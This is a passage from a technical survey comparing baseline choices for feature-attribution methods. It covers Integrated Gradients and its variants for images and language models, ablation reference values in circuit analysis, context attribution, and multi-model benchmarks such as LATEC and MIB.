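The design makes a shortcut through the background unlikely, but objects other than the target may still matter, because a network may have to use their features to distinguish them from the small metal cube. The plain floor could also distort a comparison of baselines. The grey floor can get some attribution by accident with a black baseline but almost none with a baseline of its own colour, which gives the matching baseline an advantage that it would lose on ordinary photographs.

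FunnyBirds, an earlier benchmark by Hesse and colleagues, addresses the objection more directly. It uses artificial birds with separate parts and removes individual parts to find out which ones the network needs. The answer therefore comes from the network rather than from the rule behind the data, much as covering the corner of the decoy digits confirmed that the network used it. Hesse and colleagues report that zeros scored higher than uniform noise on this benchmark for both IG (0.587 against 0.562) and RISE (0.576 against 0.549). For IG, this reverses the result on ImageNet. The gaps are small, but someone explaining a network for retinal scans can't safely take a baseline from either benchmark and would do better to run the single-patch test on the scans.

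## Baselines in language models

A sentence has no in-between states like those of a photograph fading gradually to black. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned during training, in a table. In BERT-Base, a 2018 model used in many experiments on text baselines, each embedding has 768 numbers.

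Tokens are discrete entries in a vocabulary, so a model's output has no gradient with respect to them. IG instead attributes the output to each number in a token's embedding, and software sums these attributions to get a score for the token. The baseline is usually a single embedding, repeated for every token in the sentence.

### Halfway between two words

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with "good" at (4, 2) and the baseline at (0, 0). The midpoint of IG's path is then (2, 1). There may be no word at that point, and the nearest word could be unrelated to "good", such as "chair" at (2, 0). The model was trained only on embeddings from its table, so its gradient at (2, 1) may be a poor guide to how it handles words.

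Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measure this problem as the average distance from the points on the path to the nearest word. Their method, discretised IG (DIG), bends the path so that it passes close to real words:

1. Start at the word's embedding and find its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Choose the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment for all its numbers to lie between the word's and the baseline's.
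3. Adjust it, add the result to the path, and repeat from that neighbour for a set number of steps before ending at the baseline.

They tested DIG on BERT and two related models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, that classify film reviews as positive or negative. For DistilBERT on SST2, a dataset of single sentences, DIG reduced the average distance from 0.344 to 0.229.

One of their deletion tests replaces the top 20% of words with padding, the token that fills up short texts to a standard length. The score is the change in the log probability of the predicted class, so lower is better. For DistilBERT on the longer reviews of the IMDB dataset, IG scored −0.446 and DIG −0.878. But a version of DIG that picked its intermediate words at random from the whole vocabulary scored −0.834, so most of the gain on these reviews didn't depend on choosing words related to the original.

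### Padding or a mask

The token baselines differ in what the model receives:

| Missing token becomes | What the model receives | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | an embedding of zeros | may lie close to a real word |
| Padding | the token that fills up short texts | its embedding has no trained meaning |
| Mask token | the blank that some models learned to fill in | many models have no such token |
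| Average embedding | the mean of the vocabulary | need not resemble any word |
| Nothing (deletion) | a shorter text | has no halfway points, so IG can't use it |

Sanyal and Ren used the padding token as the baseline. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, prefers the mask token. BERT and similar models are trained to fill in masked words, so the mask token's embedding should be about equally close to every word, while the padding token's embedding could be close to a word with a specific meaning.

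Enguehard compared both baselines on the same three models and three sets of film reviews. The table shows the comprehensiveness scores for DistilBERT on SST2. Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted class's probability falls when the test removes the top 20% of words by attribution, so higher is better. The last row is Enguehard's own method, sequential IG (SIG).

| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
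|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| DIG | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| SIG | 0.466 | 0.473 |

In all nine combinations of model and dataset, DIG beats IG with a padding baseline but loses to IG with a mask baseline. Switching from padding to the mask raised IG's score by 0.19 on average, while switching from IG to SIG with the mask added only another 0.03. As with the image methods that change the path, much of DIG's apparent advantage came from comparing it with IG on a weak baseline.

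Comprehensiveness is a safer measure here than the log-probability test. Gradient-times-input doesn't use the chosen baseline, so its scores should be the same in both sets of runs. Its comprehensiveness hardly changed, but its log-probability score for BERT on IMDB went from −0.654 to −0.291, probably because the replacement token in the log-probability test changed along with the baseline.

In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) propose another path that stays close to real words. They report that it outperforms existing methods on almost all measures for sentiment and question answering.

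### Sequential IG is occlusion

SIG addresses a different problem with IG's path. IG moves all the words towards the baseline at once, so the intermediate sentences may mean something quite different from the original. SIG moves one word at a time along a straight line from the mask and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. If x̄ⁱ is the sentence with word i masked, and j runs over the numbers in that word's embedding, completeness gives

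$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

The right-hand side is the word's occlusion score, with the mask as the baseline. SIG then divides all the scores in the sentence by the same number, which doesn't change their order. So when SIG is computed exactly, it ranks the words in the same order as occlusion does.

This matters in practice because SIG is slow. A 25-word sentence with 50 steps per word requires 1,250 gradient computations, whereas occlusion requires 26 runs of the model. Enguehard names computing time as SIG's main drawback, reporting about five days for 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT, and suggests taking fewer steps. But occlusion would be faster and have no approximation error. SIG's good results are best read as evidence for occlusion with a mask token. Like occlusion, SIG lacks completeness over the whole sentence.

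### Which removal disturbs the model least?

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed random tokens from text in five ways and recorded how far the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa fell. They replaced each token with the mask token, replaced it with the zero vector, deleted it, blocked the model's attention to it so that no other token could use it, or averaged the predictions over replacement words that a language model proposed.

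The mask token and blocked attention did best. On SST2, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with the zero vector than with the mask. Averaging over proposed words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, although it produces the most natural text.

Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a sign of how familiar the altered text is to the model. The result for proposed words shows a problem with this. Filling the gap in "the film was ___" with "great" produces an ordinary sentence but gives the model false evidence of a good review. Accuracy can fall because the text is unfamiliar or because the replacement is misleading, and the test doesn't distinguish between these causes.

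### Training the model on gaps

BERT is pretrained with mask tokens, but after fine-tuning on complete sentences it may no longer handle them reliably. Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model fine-tuned to classify single words as positive or negative. An explanation that masks the word compares the model's output on the word with its output on a lone mask. The fine-tuning data included no lone masks, so the output on the mask depends largely on pretraining and the random seed. They call such explanations "socially misaligned" because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from the data.

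One remedy is to add a second copy of every training example, with the same label but most of its tokens removed at random. Across six datasets, accuracy on complete text fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on text with tokens removed rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the ways of removing tokens almost disappeared.

Retraining also changed deletion scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short documents, the best explanation from a random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.8 points on ordinary models and 31.6 on retrained ones. The score on ordinary models was probably higher partly because they responded erratically to missing text, so a lower score on a retrained model doesn't mean that the explanation is worse.

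*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) extends the idea to any number of missing tokens. Its method leaves half of each training batch intact and masks a random share of the tokens in the other half, from 0% to 100%. On 16 datasets, RoBERTa trained this way lost no accuracy on complete text, though it needed roughly twice as many passes through the data. On fully masked text, the new models matched the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, while ordinary fine-tuned models did worse.

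This gives the mask baseline a clear meaning. A model trained this way should predict roughly the class frequencies for a fully masked text, which is the right prediction when none of the text is known. IG from that baseline explains how the words moved the model away from those frequencies. Because the masks are placed at random, their positions don't reveal the class, as they can in ROAR.

Madsen and colleagues then masked the top-scoring tokens in steps, recomputed the tokens' scores after each step, and measured the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. On SST2, the method that masks one token at a time scored 51.6 and IG scored 31.8 (higher is better). On bAbI-2, a set of artificial stories, the two methods scored almost the same, at 40.2 and 40.3. Part of the gap on SST2 arises because the test also masks tokens, which favors the masking method.

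The method suits models that already have a mask token. Chat models usually learn to predict the next token and have no mask token. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding one through further training, or telling the model in the prompt that a marker stands for redacted text, but they leave testing to future work.

### Ablating a head or a neuron

Ablation applies occlusion to part of the model instead of part of the input, and it requires the same choice of baseline. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a block of neurons, which processes each token separately. Ablating a head or neuron means replacing its output with a reference value, running the rest of the model as usual, and recording how the final output changes.

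Researchers commonly use four reference values:

- zero
- the component's mean output over a dataset
- its output on another prompt, which can be random ("resampling") or a counterfactual, a copy of the original prompt with one relevant detail changed
- a constant learned for the purpose, which is known as optimal ablation

Suppose two heads each write one number and the next layer adds them. Head A writes 10 on every prompt. Head B writes 1 on half the prompts and 5 on the other half, so its mean is 3. On a prompt where B writes 5, the output is 15, and ablation lowers it by these amounts:

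| Reference value | Drop when ablating A | Drop when ablating B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 5 |
| Mean | 0 | 2 |
| Output on a prompt where B writes 1 | 0 | 4 |

Zero ablation makes A the more important head, while mean ablation makes it irrelevant. The output would be very different without A, but A does the same thing on every prompt, so it can't explain why this prompt gets 15 and another gets 11. If A's constant output caused later layers to produce a name, zero ablation would help explain why the model produces a name at all, and mean ablation would help explain why it picks a particular name.

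### Deleting information and adding false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablation can damage a prediction. It deletes information used for the prediction, and it can disrupt later layers by giving them a value that fits a different prompt or no prompt at all. They call the second effect "spoofing".

Spoofing can occur on its own, for example when a head writes +1 or −1 with equal probability and the next layer squares the number. The output is 1 on every prompt, so losing the sign doesn't affect it. But the head's mean is 0, so zero and mean ablation both change the output from 1 to 0. The head looks essential only because ablation replaces its value with 0, which it never writes. A learned constant would be +1 or −1 and leave the output unchanged.

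Optimal ablation searches for the constant a that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original ones over many prompts:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(X),\, M(X)\big)\big]$$

M is the full model, M_a is the model with the component fixed at a, and 𝓛 measures how far apart their predictions are. No reference value chosen independently of the prompt can give a lower average 𝓛 than the best constant a. Drawing the value at random gives an average of the results for many constants, which can't be lower than the result for the best one.

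Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), using the standard indirect object identification (IOI) task. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". For the median component, the table shows the damage from the learned constant as a share of the damage from each of the other reference values. The last column shows how closely each ranking of components agrees with the ranking from counterfactual prompts, in which other names replace the original ones.

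| Reference value | Learned constant's damage as a share | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Learned constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as replacing the output with a learned constant. Li and Janson attribute all of the excess to spoofing, at least for reference values that don't depend on the prompt. This follows from their definition of importance, which is based on how well the model could perform without the information in the component's output. By the same definition, head A has no importance, because its learned constant is 10.

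Li and Janson also tried a learned constant as a token baseline. GPT-2 XL completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Paris". Earlier researchers added random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", then restored the original output of a few layers at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back. With noise, the best group of five attention layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability on average over many such facts. With a learned constant instead, the best group recovered 42.6%, while recovery from the middle layers fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. The peak is higher partly because Li and Janson trained the constant to maximize recovery. The lower scores in the middle layers are better evidence that the method separates important layers from unimportant ones.

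### One circuit, many scores

Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out a task. To test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still behaves as before. For indirect object identification (IOI), they usually measure faithfulness as the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names in the ablated model, as a percentage of that difference in the full model.

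The best-known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small originally scored 87% for faithfulness under mean ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested it with other methods in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Replacing component outputs with those from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with means. Ablating the connections between components instead of whole components gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Some combinations of methods gave scores below 0%. Computing the mean over more prompts also raised the score.

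The order of the arithmetic also affected the result. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's gaps are both 2. Averaging the gaps before dividing gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Miller and colleagues also found large differences between prompts in the real data, so a circuit can match the model on average and fail on many individual prompts.

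The reference value also changes which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with tiny transformers that a program builds from known rules. One of them computes, at each position in a text, the share of characters so far that are "x". It uses each character's position, which is the same in every text of the same length. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection that carries it belongs to the circuit. Resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out of the circuit.

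An earlier study tested three search algorithms that relied on resampling but scored them against the zero-ablation circuit, and they seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the resampling circuit, all three found it perfectly.

Li and Janson report similarly large effects on real circuits. With 1,000 connections left intact on IOI, the best circuit under learned constants did 32% less damage than the best under counterfactual prompts, 62% less than under means and 88% less than under random prompts. They also compared the hand-made IOI circuit with automatically found ones that were no larger. The automatic circuits did 84–85% less damage than the hand-made one under the other reference values, but only 29% less under learned constants. Li and Janson count this in favour of learned constants because people found the hand-made circuit through careful study, so their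 argument depends on how good that circuit is.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares search methods on the same models and tasks. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, where B means billion parameters. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

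A real model has so many connections that ablating each one separately takes too long. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each ablation by multiplying the difference between a component's output and its reference value by the gradient, the same one-step approximation as in gradient-times-input. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points between the prompt and its counterfactual, so the counterfactual prompt is the IG baseline.

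The benchmark scores each method by how far its circuits' faithfulness is from the ideal value of 1, averaged over circuits of ten sizes, so lower is better. It also includes a model with a known IOI circuit, for which the score is the chance that the method ranks a true connection above a false one, so higher is better.

| Search method and reference value | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Known circuit |
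|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| EAP, mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| EAP, learned constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

On GPT-2, counterfactual prompts appear ten times as good as means. But the benchmark tests every circuit with counterfactual ablation, which favors the search method that also uses it, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. On the known circuit, where scoring involves no ablation, the mean and the learned constant do slightly better. These differences are small and come from one model, so they don't show that means are better, only that the large gap on GPT-2 isn't enough to decide which baseline is better. Testing each circuit with mean ablation as well would help decide this.

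The gap also depends on the task. For Llama on the harder science questions, EAP scored 0.20 with means and 0.18 with counterfactuals. The comparison may understate how well learned constants perform, because Mueller and colleagues fitted them before the search to save computation, whereas Li and Janson fitted them together with the circuit.

The comparison between EAP and EAP-IG is fairer, since both use counterfactuals. On IOI with Qwen, the extra gradient steps cut the gap from 0.15 to 0.02, though elsewhere the two methods were often close. Measuring the effect of each connection exactly, without gradients, did worse on Qwen, with a gap of 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because the method is so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and because the effects of removing single connections may not predict what happens when many are removed at once.

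Participants in a later competition on the same benchmark tried to improve the search. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well.

### Removing passages from a prompt

People often give a chat model several documents along with a question. Context attribution scores each passage by how much it contributed to the answer, usually by deleting passages and recording how much less likely the original answer becomes. Language models accept prompts of different lengths, so the deleted passages don't need a replacement. The scores still depend on a baseline, which is the model answering from the remaining passages and what it learned in training.

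*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested four methods on Llama 3 8B and two Qwen 3 models. Two of them, AttriBoT and ContextCite, show how the test can favour a method. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores, which come from deleting one passage at a time. ContextCite deletes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the results, much like LIME.

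The study used two common measures. Drop@1 is the fall in the answer's log probability after deleting the top-ranked passage. LDS checks whether the scores predict the effects of deleting various sets of passages. Higher is better for both. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, the results were:

| Model | ContextCite, Drop@1 | AttriBoT, Drop@1 | ContextCite, LDS | AttriBoT, LDS |
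|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.66 | 23.29 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 45.20 | 92.24 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 26.51 | 27.02 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Trinh and colleagues conclude that these measures tend to favour leave-one-out methods. This tendency is clearest for Drop@1 on the Qwen models. LDS instead favours ContextCite, which had the highest LDS for every model on all three main datasets. ContextCite's linear model is designed to capture what LDS measures.

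ContextCite leads in Drop@1 on Llama, probably because AttriBoT approximated the leave-one-out scores poorly on this model. Exact leave-one-out scores always rank first the passage whose deletion lowers the probability most, so no method could beat them on Drop@1 when both use the same passages and the same probability.

Trinh and colleagues are mainly concerned with passages that repeat information the model has already learned. If a model has learned how a programming command works, deleting the page of documentation that explains it hardly changes the answer, so the page scores close to zero. They fine-tuned each model on a set of cybersecurity texts and computed the scores before and after. The scores from the three methods that use the answer's probability shifted downwards, and the ranking of the passages changed considerably.

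The lower score is correct because the model had changed and no longer needed the passage, though they regard it as unfaithful because the passage supports the answer as well as it did before. In randomisation tests for attribution maps, a map that stays the same after the model changes is even a warning sign. The low score becomes misleading when someone takes it to mean that the passage doesn't support the answer and discards the page as evidence. Deleting text can't show whether the passage supports the answer, since the model's memory stays in place. Someone who wants a citation has to check the passage against the answer, whatever the model would have written without it.

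## Comparing baselines across many models and datasets

Many experiments that compare baselines use a single network, as Sturmfels and colleagues did with Inception V4. The results of such experiments may not hold for other networks or datasets. In Hesse and colleagues' tests, for example, uniform noise was a better baseline for IG than zeros on ImageNet but a worse one on images of artificial birds.

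### How far a ranking carries over

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how often changing the network or dataset changes the ranking of attribution methods in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. They ran deletion tests on eight methods, using six convolutional networks and four image datasets (satellite images, food, places and ImageNet). They tested 13 network-dataset pairings with both deletion orders, most important pixels first and least important first, for a total of 26 test cases.

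For nine of the pairings, they computed the rank correlation between the results and counted correlations above 0.8 as strong. Of 18 correlations, 2 were strong when only the network changed, and 5 of 18 were strong when only the dataset changed. None of the nine correlations between the two deletion orders was strong.

This threshold is fairly strict. If the best of eight methods drops to fifth place and the others keep their order, the correlation is 0.76. Methods with nearly equal scores can also swap places by chance. Even so, the best method on one network doesn't reliably predict the best on another. Duan and colleagues also tried a more careful replacement value in four of the cases, filling the deleted pixels with ROAD's weighted averages, but none of the rankings correlated strongly.

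The stage of training mattered much less. A ResNet-18 trained on satellite images gave almost the same ranking after 100, 150 and 200 passes through the data. Ten saved versions of one network would therefore add much less to a comparison than ten different networks.

### What to vary and what it costs

A large comparison of baselines has to vary the baseline itself, the replacement value, the network, the dataset, the metric and the number of samples per map, since each of these can change the ranking. Suppose a researcher compares 6 baselines on 10 kinds of network and 5 datasets, with 1,000 images from each dataset:

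| Task | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Train the networks | 10 × 5 | 50 networks |
| Compute attribution maps | 6 × 10 × 5 × 1,000 | 300,000 maps |
| Use 500 gradients per map | 300,000 × 500 | 150 million gradients |
| Run deletion tests with 5 replacement values and 20 steps | 300,000 × 5 × 20 | 30 million forward passes |

A forward pass runs the network once on one image. A gradient also needs a backward pass and takes roughly as long as three forward passes, so the maps need about 15 times as much computation as the tests. At 1,000 gradients a second, the maps would take about 42 hours. The researcher can reuse them, so five more replacement values would add only about 6% to the total computation, and there is little reason to test with only one.

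Tests that involve training take much more compute. ROAR, with five levels of deletion and five repeats, would require training 7,500 new networks. Hesse and colleagues' single-patch test would require fine-tuning 50 networks, because the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every baseline.

The researcher also has to divide the budget between networks and images. Suppose the advantage of one baseline over another varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.05, and between images on the same network with a standard deviation of 0.2. With S networks and n images for each, the standard error of the average advantage is

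$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05^2}{S} + \frac{0.2^2}{S\,n}}$$

| Networks | Images for each | Gradients per baseline | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5 million | 0.050 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 million | 0.016 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 25 million | 0.007 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.25 million | 0.008 |

The first two rows use the same number of gradients, but spreading them over ten networks cuts the standard error by two thirds. The last row uses a twentieth of the gradients in the row above it and is almost as precise. The calculation assumes the networks are a random sample of those that people use, which ten variants of ResNet would not be. Someone who wants to explain only one particular network, however, needs many images, because 50 would leave a standard error of 0.028.

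### LATEC

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 attribution methods on nine datasets using 20 metrics, a comparison they call LATEC. Three datasets contain images, three contain volumes (3D medical scans) and three contain point clouds, which describe an object's surface as a set of points in space. Each dataset has three networks, one of which is a transformer. Some methods work only on transformers and others don't work on point clouds, which leaves 378 combinations of method, network and dataset, or 7,560 when each is paired with all 20 metrics. They scored 50 inputs for each of the 7,560, which gave 378,000 scores.

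Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, including the deletion and insertion tests and ROAD. Six measure robustness, meaning how little a map changes when the input changes slightly. The other three measure complexity and favour maps that highlight few pixels.

Klein and colleagues first checked whether different metrics give a method similar ranks. If a method's rank among 14 were random under each of 11 metrics, its ranks would have a standard deviation of about 4. They used Levene's test, a standard way to compare spreads, to check whether the actual ranks were significantly closer together than that. On images, the ranks were usually significantly closer for KernelSHAP, expected gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's scores over many baselines. For occlusion, gradient-times-input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), they were significantly closer in only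 about 27% of cases, compared with about 10% expected for random ranks.

Most of the faithfulness metrics agreed in ranking KernelSHAP near the bottom, so agreement between metrics doesn't mean that a method is good. Disagreement often arises because one metric works like the method being evaluated. For example, Occlusion, which covers whole regions, ranked third of 17 on images in a test that also removes regions, but 12th, 15th and 16th in three tests that remove or restore pixels in small steps.

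### Aggregate, then rank

A deletion score and a squared error have different units, so averaging them makes no sense. Klein and colleagues combine metrics in four steps, which they call "aggregate-then-rank":

1. For each network and dataset, take a method's median score over the 50 inputs.
2. Average these medians over all the networks and datasets with the same type of data.
3. Rank the methods by this average, separately for each metric.
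4. Report the mean and the spread of each method's ranks over the metrics.

The spread in ranks is useful because a method that always ranks sixth is a safer choice than one that ranks first and eleventh equally often. However, the mean rank counts similar metrics separately, so it depends partly on how many metrics of each kind the benchmark includes. For example, LATEC's pixel deletion and insertion tests tend to rank methods alike, while ROAD's ranks are negatively correlated with theirs on images.

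Averaging before ranking can also hide reversals between networks. Suppose a blurred baseline beats a black one by 0.10 on one network and loses by 0.02 on two others. The blurred baseline ranks first on average, although it lost on two of the three networks. The number of losses also matters to someone choosing a baseline for a new network.

### Two comparisons of baselines inside LATEC

LATEC compares several attribution methods, including two pairs that differ mainly in the baseline. One pair is IG and expected gradients, and the other is DeepLIFT and DeepLIFT SHAP. IG and DeepLIFT use a baseline of zeros, while the other two methods average over many baselines. The table gives each method's rank for faithfulness, where 1 is best. Tied methods get the average of their ranks, so some ranks end in .5.

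| Data and networks | Methods ranked | IG | Expected gradients | DeepLIFT | DeepLIFT SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, convolutional | 14 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Images, transformers | 17 | 6.5 | 1 | 11.5 | 3 |
| Volumes, convolutional | 14 | 1 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Volumes, transformers | 17 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Point clouds, convolutional | 11 | 5 | 11 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Point clouds, transformers | 14 | 6 | 7 | 4.5 | 8.5 |

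On images, averaging over baselines performed best in all four comparisons. This agrees with the deletion tests by Sturmfels and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, and LATEC extends the evidence to retinal scans, satellite images and transformers. A baseline of zeros performed best in three of the four comparisons on volumes and in all four on point clouds.

Klein and colleagues conclude that expected gradients consistently ranks among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness, and recommend it as a first choice in many situations. They note that none of 18 earlier evaluation studies had tested it. Their recommendation is sound for images but too strong for point clouds, where expected gradients ranked last of 11 methods on the convolutional networks.

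Several factors may explain the poor result on point clouds. The points have no natural order, so subtracting one cloud from another can pair the tip of an aeroplane's wing with the leg of a chair. Blends between the two clouds may look like neither object. Expected gradients also used only 16 samples per point cloud, compared with 40 per image or volume, so its random error was larger.

The replacement values may also have contributed. Four of the 11 faithfulness metrics remove a point by moving it to the centre of the object, at (0, 0, 0), which is the baseline that IG and DeepLIFT use. The same four metrics remove parts of a volume by making them black, which probably also matches the zero baseline. On ImageNet photographs, zero usually stands for an average colour, so black pixels don't match it. LATEC's results can't separate these explanations. Rescoring the published maps with other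 replacement values would help, without requiring new gradients.

The methods in each pair also differ in more than their baselines. IG used 30 evenly spaced steps, while expected gradients used random points and added a little noise. LATEC keeps only positive attributions, so its scores don't measure how well each baseline helps identify pixels that lower the output.

### Settings chosen by eye

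Klein and colleagues chose each method's settings by looking at maps for five inputs per dataset. They argue that this is what users do, and that tuning the settings on the metrics would bias the results. But tuning by eye also introduces bias, because it favours settings that make the maps look plausible, which can be misleading, as the decoy digits show.

Some settings also look too low for a fair comparison. LIME and KernelSHAP used 10 altered inputs per explanation. LATEC's 16-by-16-pixel patches divide a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into 196 regions, and 10 samples can't determine the separate effects of that many regions. Both methods ranked near the bottom for faithfulness on images, which may reflect this setting more than the methods.

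As a check, Klein and colleagues tried three settings each for expected gradients, IG and DeepLIFT on ImageNet. Most differences were not statistically significant, although more noise in expected gradients made its maps more robust. If the check used the same 50 images as the main comparison, it could easily have missed moderate differences.

LATEC also found that rankings usually carried over between datasets and networks. This seems to contradict Duan and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. LATEC averaged ranks over many metrics, which evens out the quirks of each one, while Duan and colleagues compared rankings from single deletion tests. LATEC also includes methods that do badly almost everywhere, and these raise the correlation between rankings even if the leading methods change places. Duan and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to choosing between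 two good baselines.

### Twelve baselines on two networks

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) compared twelve baselines on two ImageNet networks, the vision transformer EVA-02 and the convolutional network ResNet101. They tested only their own attribution method, ERIG.

ERIG follows the same straight line as IG. At each point it divides the change in output, dF, among the pixels, with larger shares for pixels where the output has a steeper slope g:

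$$\mathrm{ERIG}_i = \int \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}\,dF$$

A larger τ makes the shares more equal, and the main experiments use τ = 3. The shares always add up to 1, so ERIG satisfies completeness.

ERIG's formula lacks IG's factor (x − x′), so a pixel can get a score even if it equals its baseline value. For the 2-by-3 rectangle with a baseline of (2, 0), IG assigns 0 to the width and 6 to the height, while ERIG with τ = 3 assigns about 2.5 and 3.5. ERIG therefore avoids the killer whale problem, one of the main ways the baseline affects IG, so the results below may understate how much the baseline matters for IG.

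The table shows six of the twelve baselines. Insertion is the area under the insertion curve. Overlap is how well the bright parts of the map match a human-drawn outline of the object, so it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Higher is better for both.

| Baseline | Insertion, EVA-02 | Insertion, ResNet101 | Overlap, EVA-02 | Overlap, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.591 | 0.489 | 0.132 | 0.162 |
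| Average colour | 0.591 | 0.490 | 0.123 | 0.156 |
| Blurred copy | 0.580 | 0.478 | 0.097 | 0.154 |
| Uniform noise | 0.618 | 0.455 | 0.091 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.612 | 0.457 | 0.032 | 0.158 |
| Pixels shuffled within small windows | 0.549 | 0.425 | 0.027 | 0.137 |

Uniform noise had the best insertion score of all twelve baselines on EVA-02, but it did worse than zeros on ResNet101. Its overlap score was 31% lower than that of zeros on EVA-02 but the best of all on ResNet101. Gaussian noise lowered the overlap by three quarters on EVA-02 and hardly changed it on ResNet101.

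The ranking of baselines also depended on the metric, even on the same network. On EVA-02, uniform noise had the best insertion score, but its deletion score of 0.549 was worse than the 0.537 for zeros (lower is better).

Constant baselines gave similar faithfulness and overlap scores on both networks, whether the constant was zero, one, an average, a median or a random colour. No other pattern held on both. Stability did depend on the constant on ResNet101, where a random colour made the maps over 100 times more sensitive to small changes in the photograph than zeros did, but it made no such difference on EVA-02.

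A comparison of attribution methods can be unfair even when they all share one baseline, because that baseline can favour one method in every test. Myana and colleagues argue that sharing a baseline keeps their main comparison with IG, Guided IG and other methods fair. But in the Spectral IG experiments on ResNet18, Guided IG beat IG with a baseline of zeros and lost to it with a blurred baseline. Each method therefore needs testing with several baselines. Two networks are also enough to show that an effect varies, but too few to show how often.

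### Ranking the rankings

Duan and colleagues propose Meta-Rank, a way to combine conflicting results. It ranks the methods within each test case and then combines the rankings, so one network with unusually large scores can't dominate. The same procedure would work for baselines.

For each pair of methods p and q, Meta-Rank computes the share P of the cases in which p ranks higher. It then looks for a score κ for each method such that the differences between the scores match the log-odds:

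$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Suppose a researcher tests three baselines in 26 cases. The training data beats blur in 20 cases, blur beats black in 20, and the training data beats black in 22. The log-odds are 1.20, 1.20 and 1.70. No set of scores can have differences that match all three, because the first two add up to 2.40 rather than 1.70. The closest fit by least squares gives the training data 0.97, blur 0 and black −0.97. If one baseline beat another in all 26 cases, the log-odds would be infinite, so the researcher would have to cap them.

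On the 26 real cases, gradient-times-input scored highest of the eight methods at 2.32, followed by IG at 2.07 and DeepLIFT at 1.08. Deconvolution, an early relative of guided backpropagation, scored lowest at −3.97. Combining the rankings takes a fraction of a second, so nearly all the time is spent on the test cases.

The order of the first three methods is suspect. Duan and colleagues used "feature ablation", which usually sets the deleted pixels to zero. Gradient-times-input implicitly compares the input with zeros, and IG and DeepLIFT usually do so by default. If these settings applied, all three methods used the same baseline as the test in all 26 cases.

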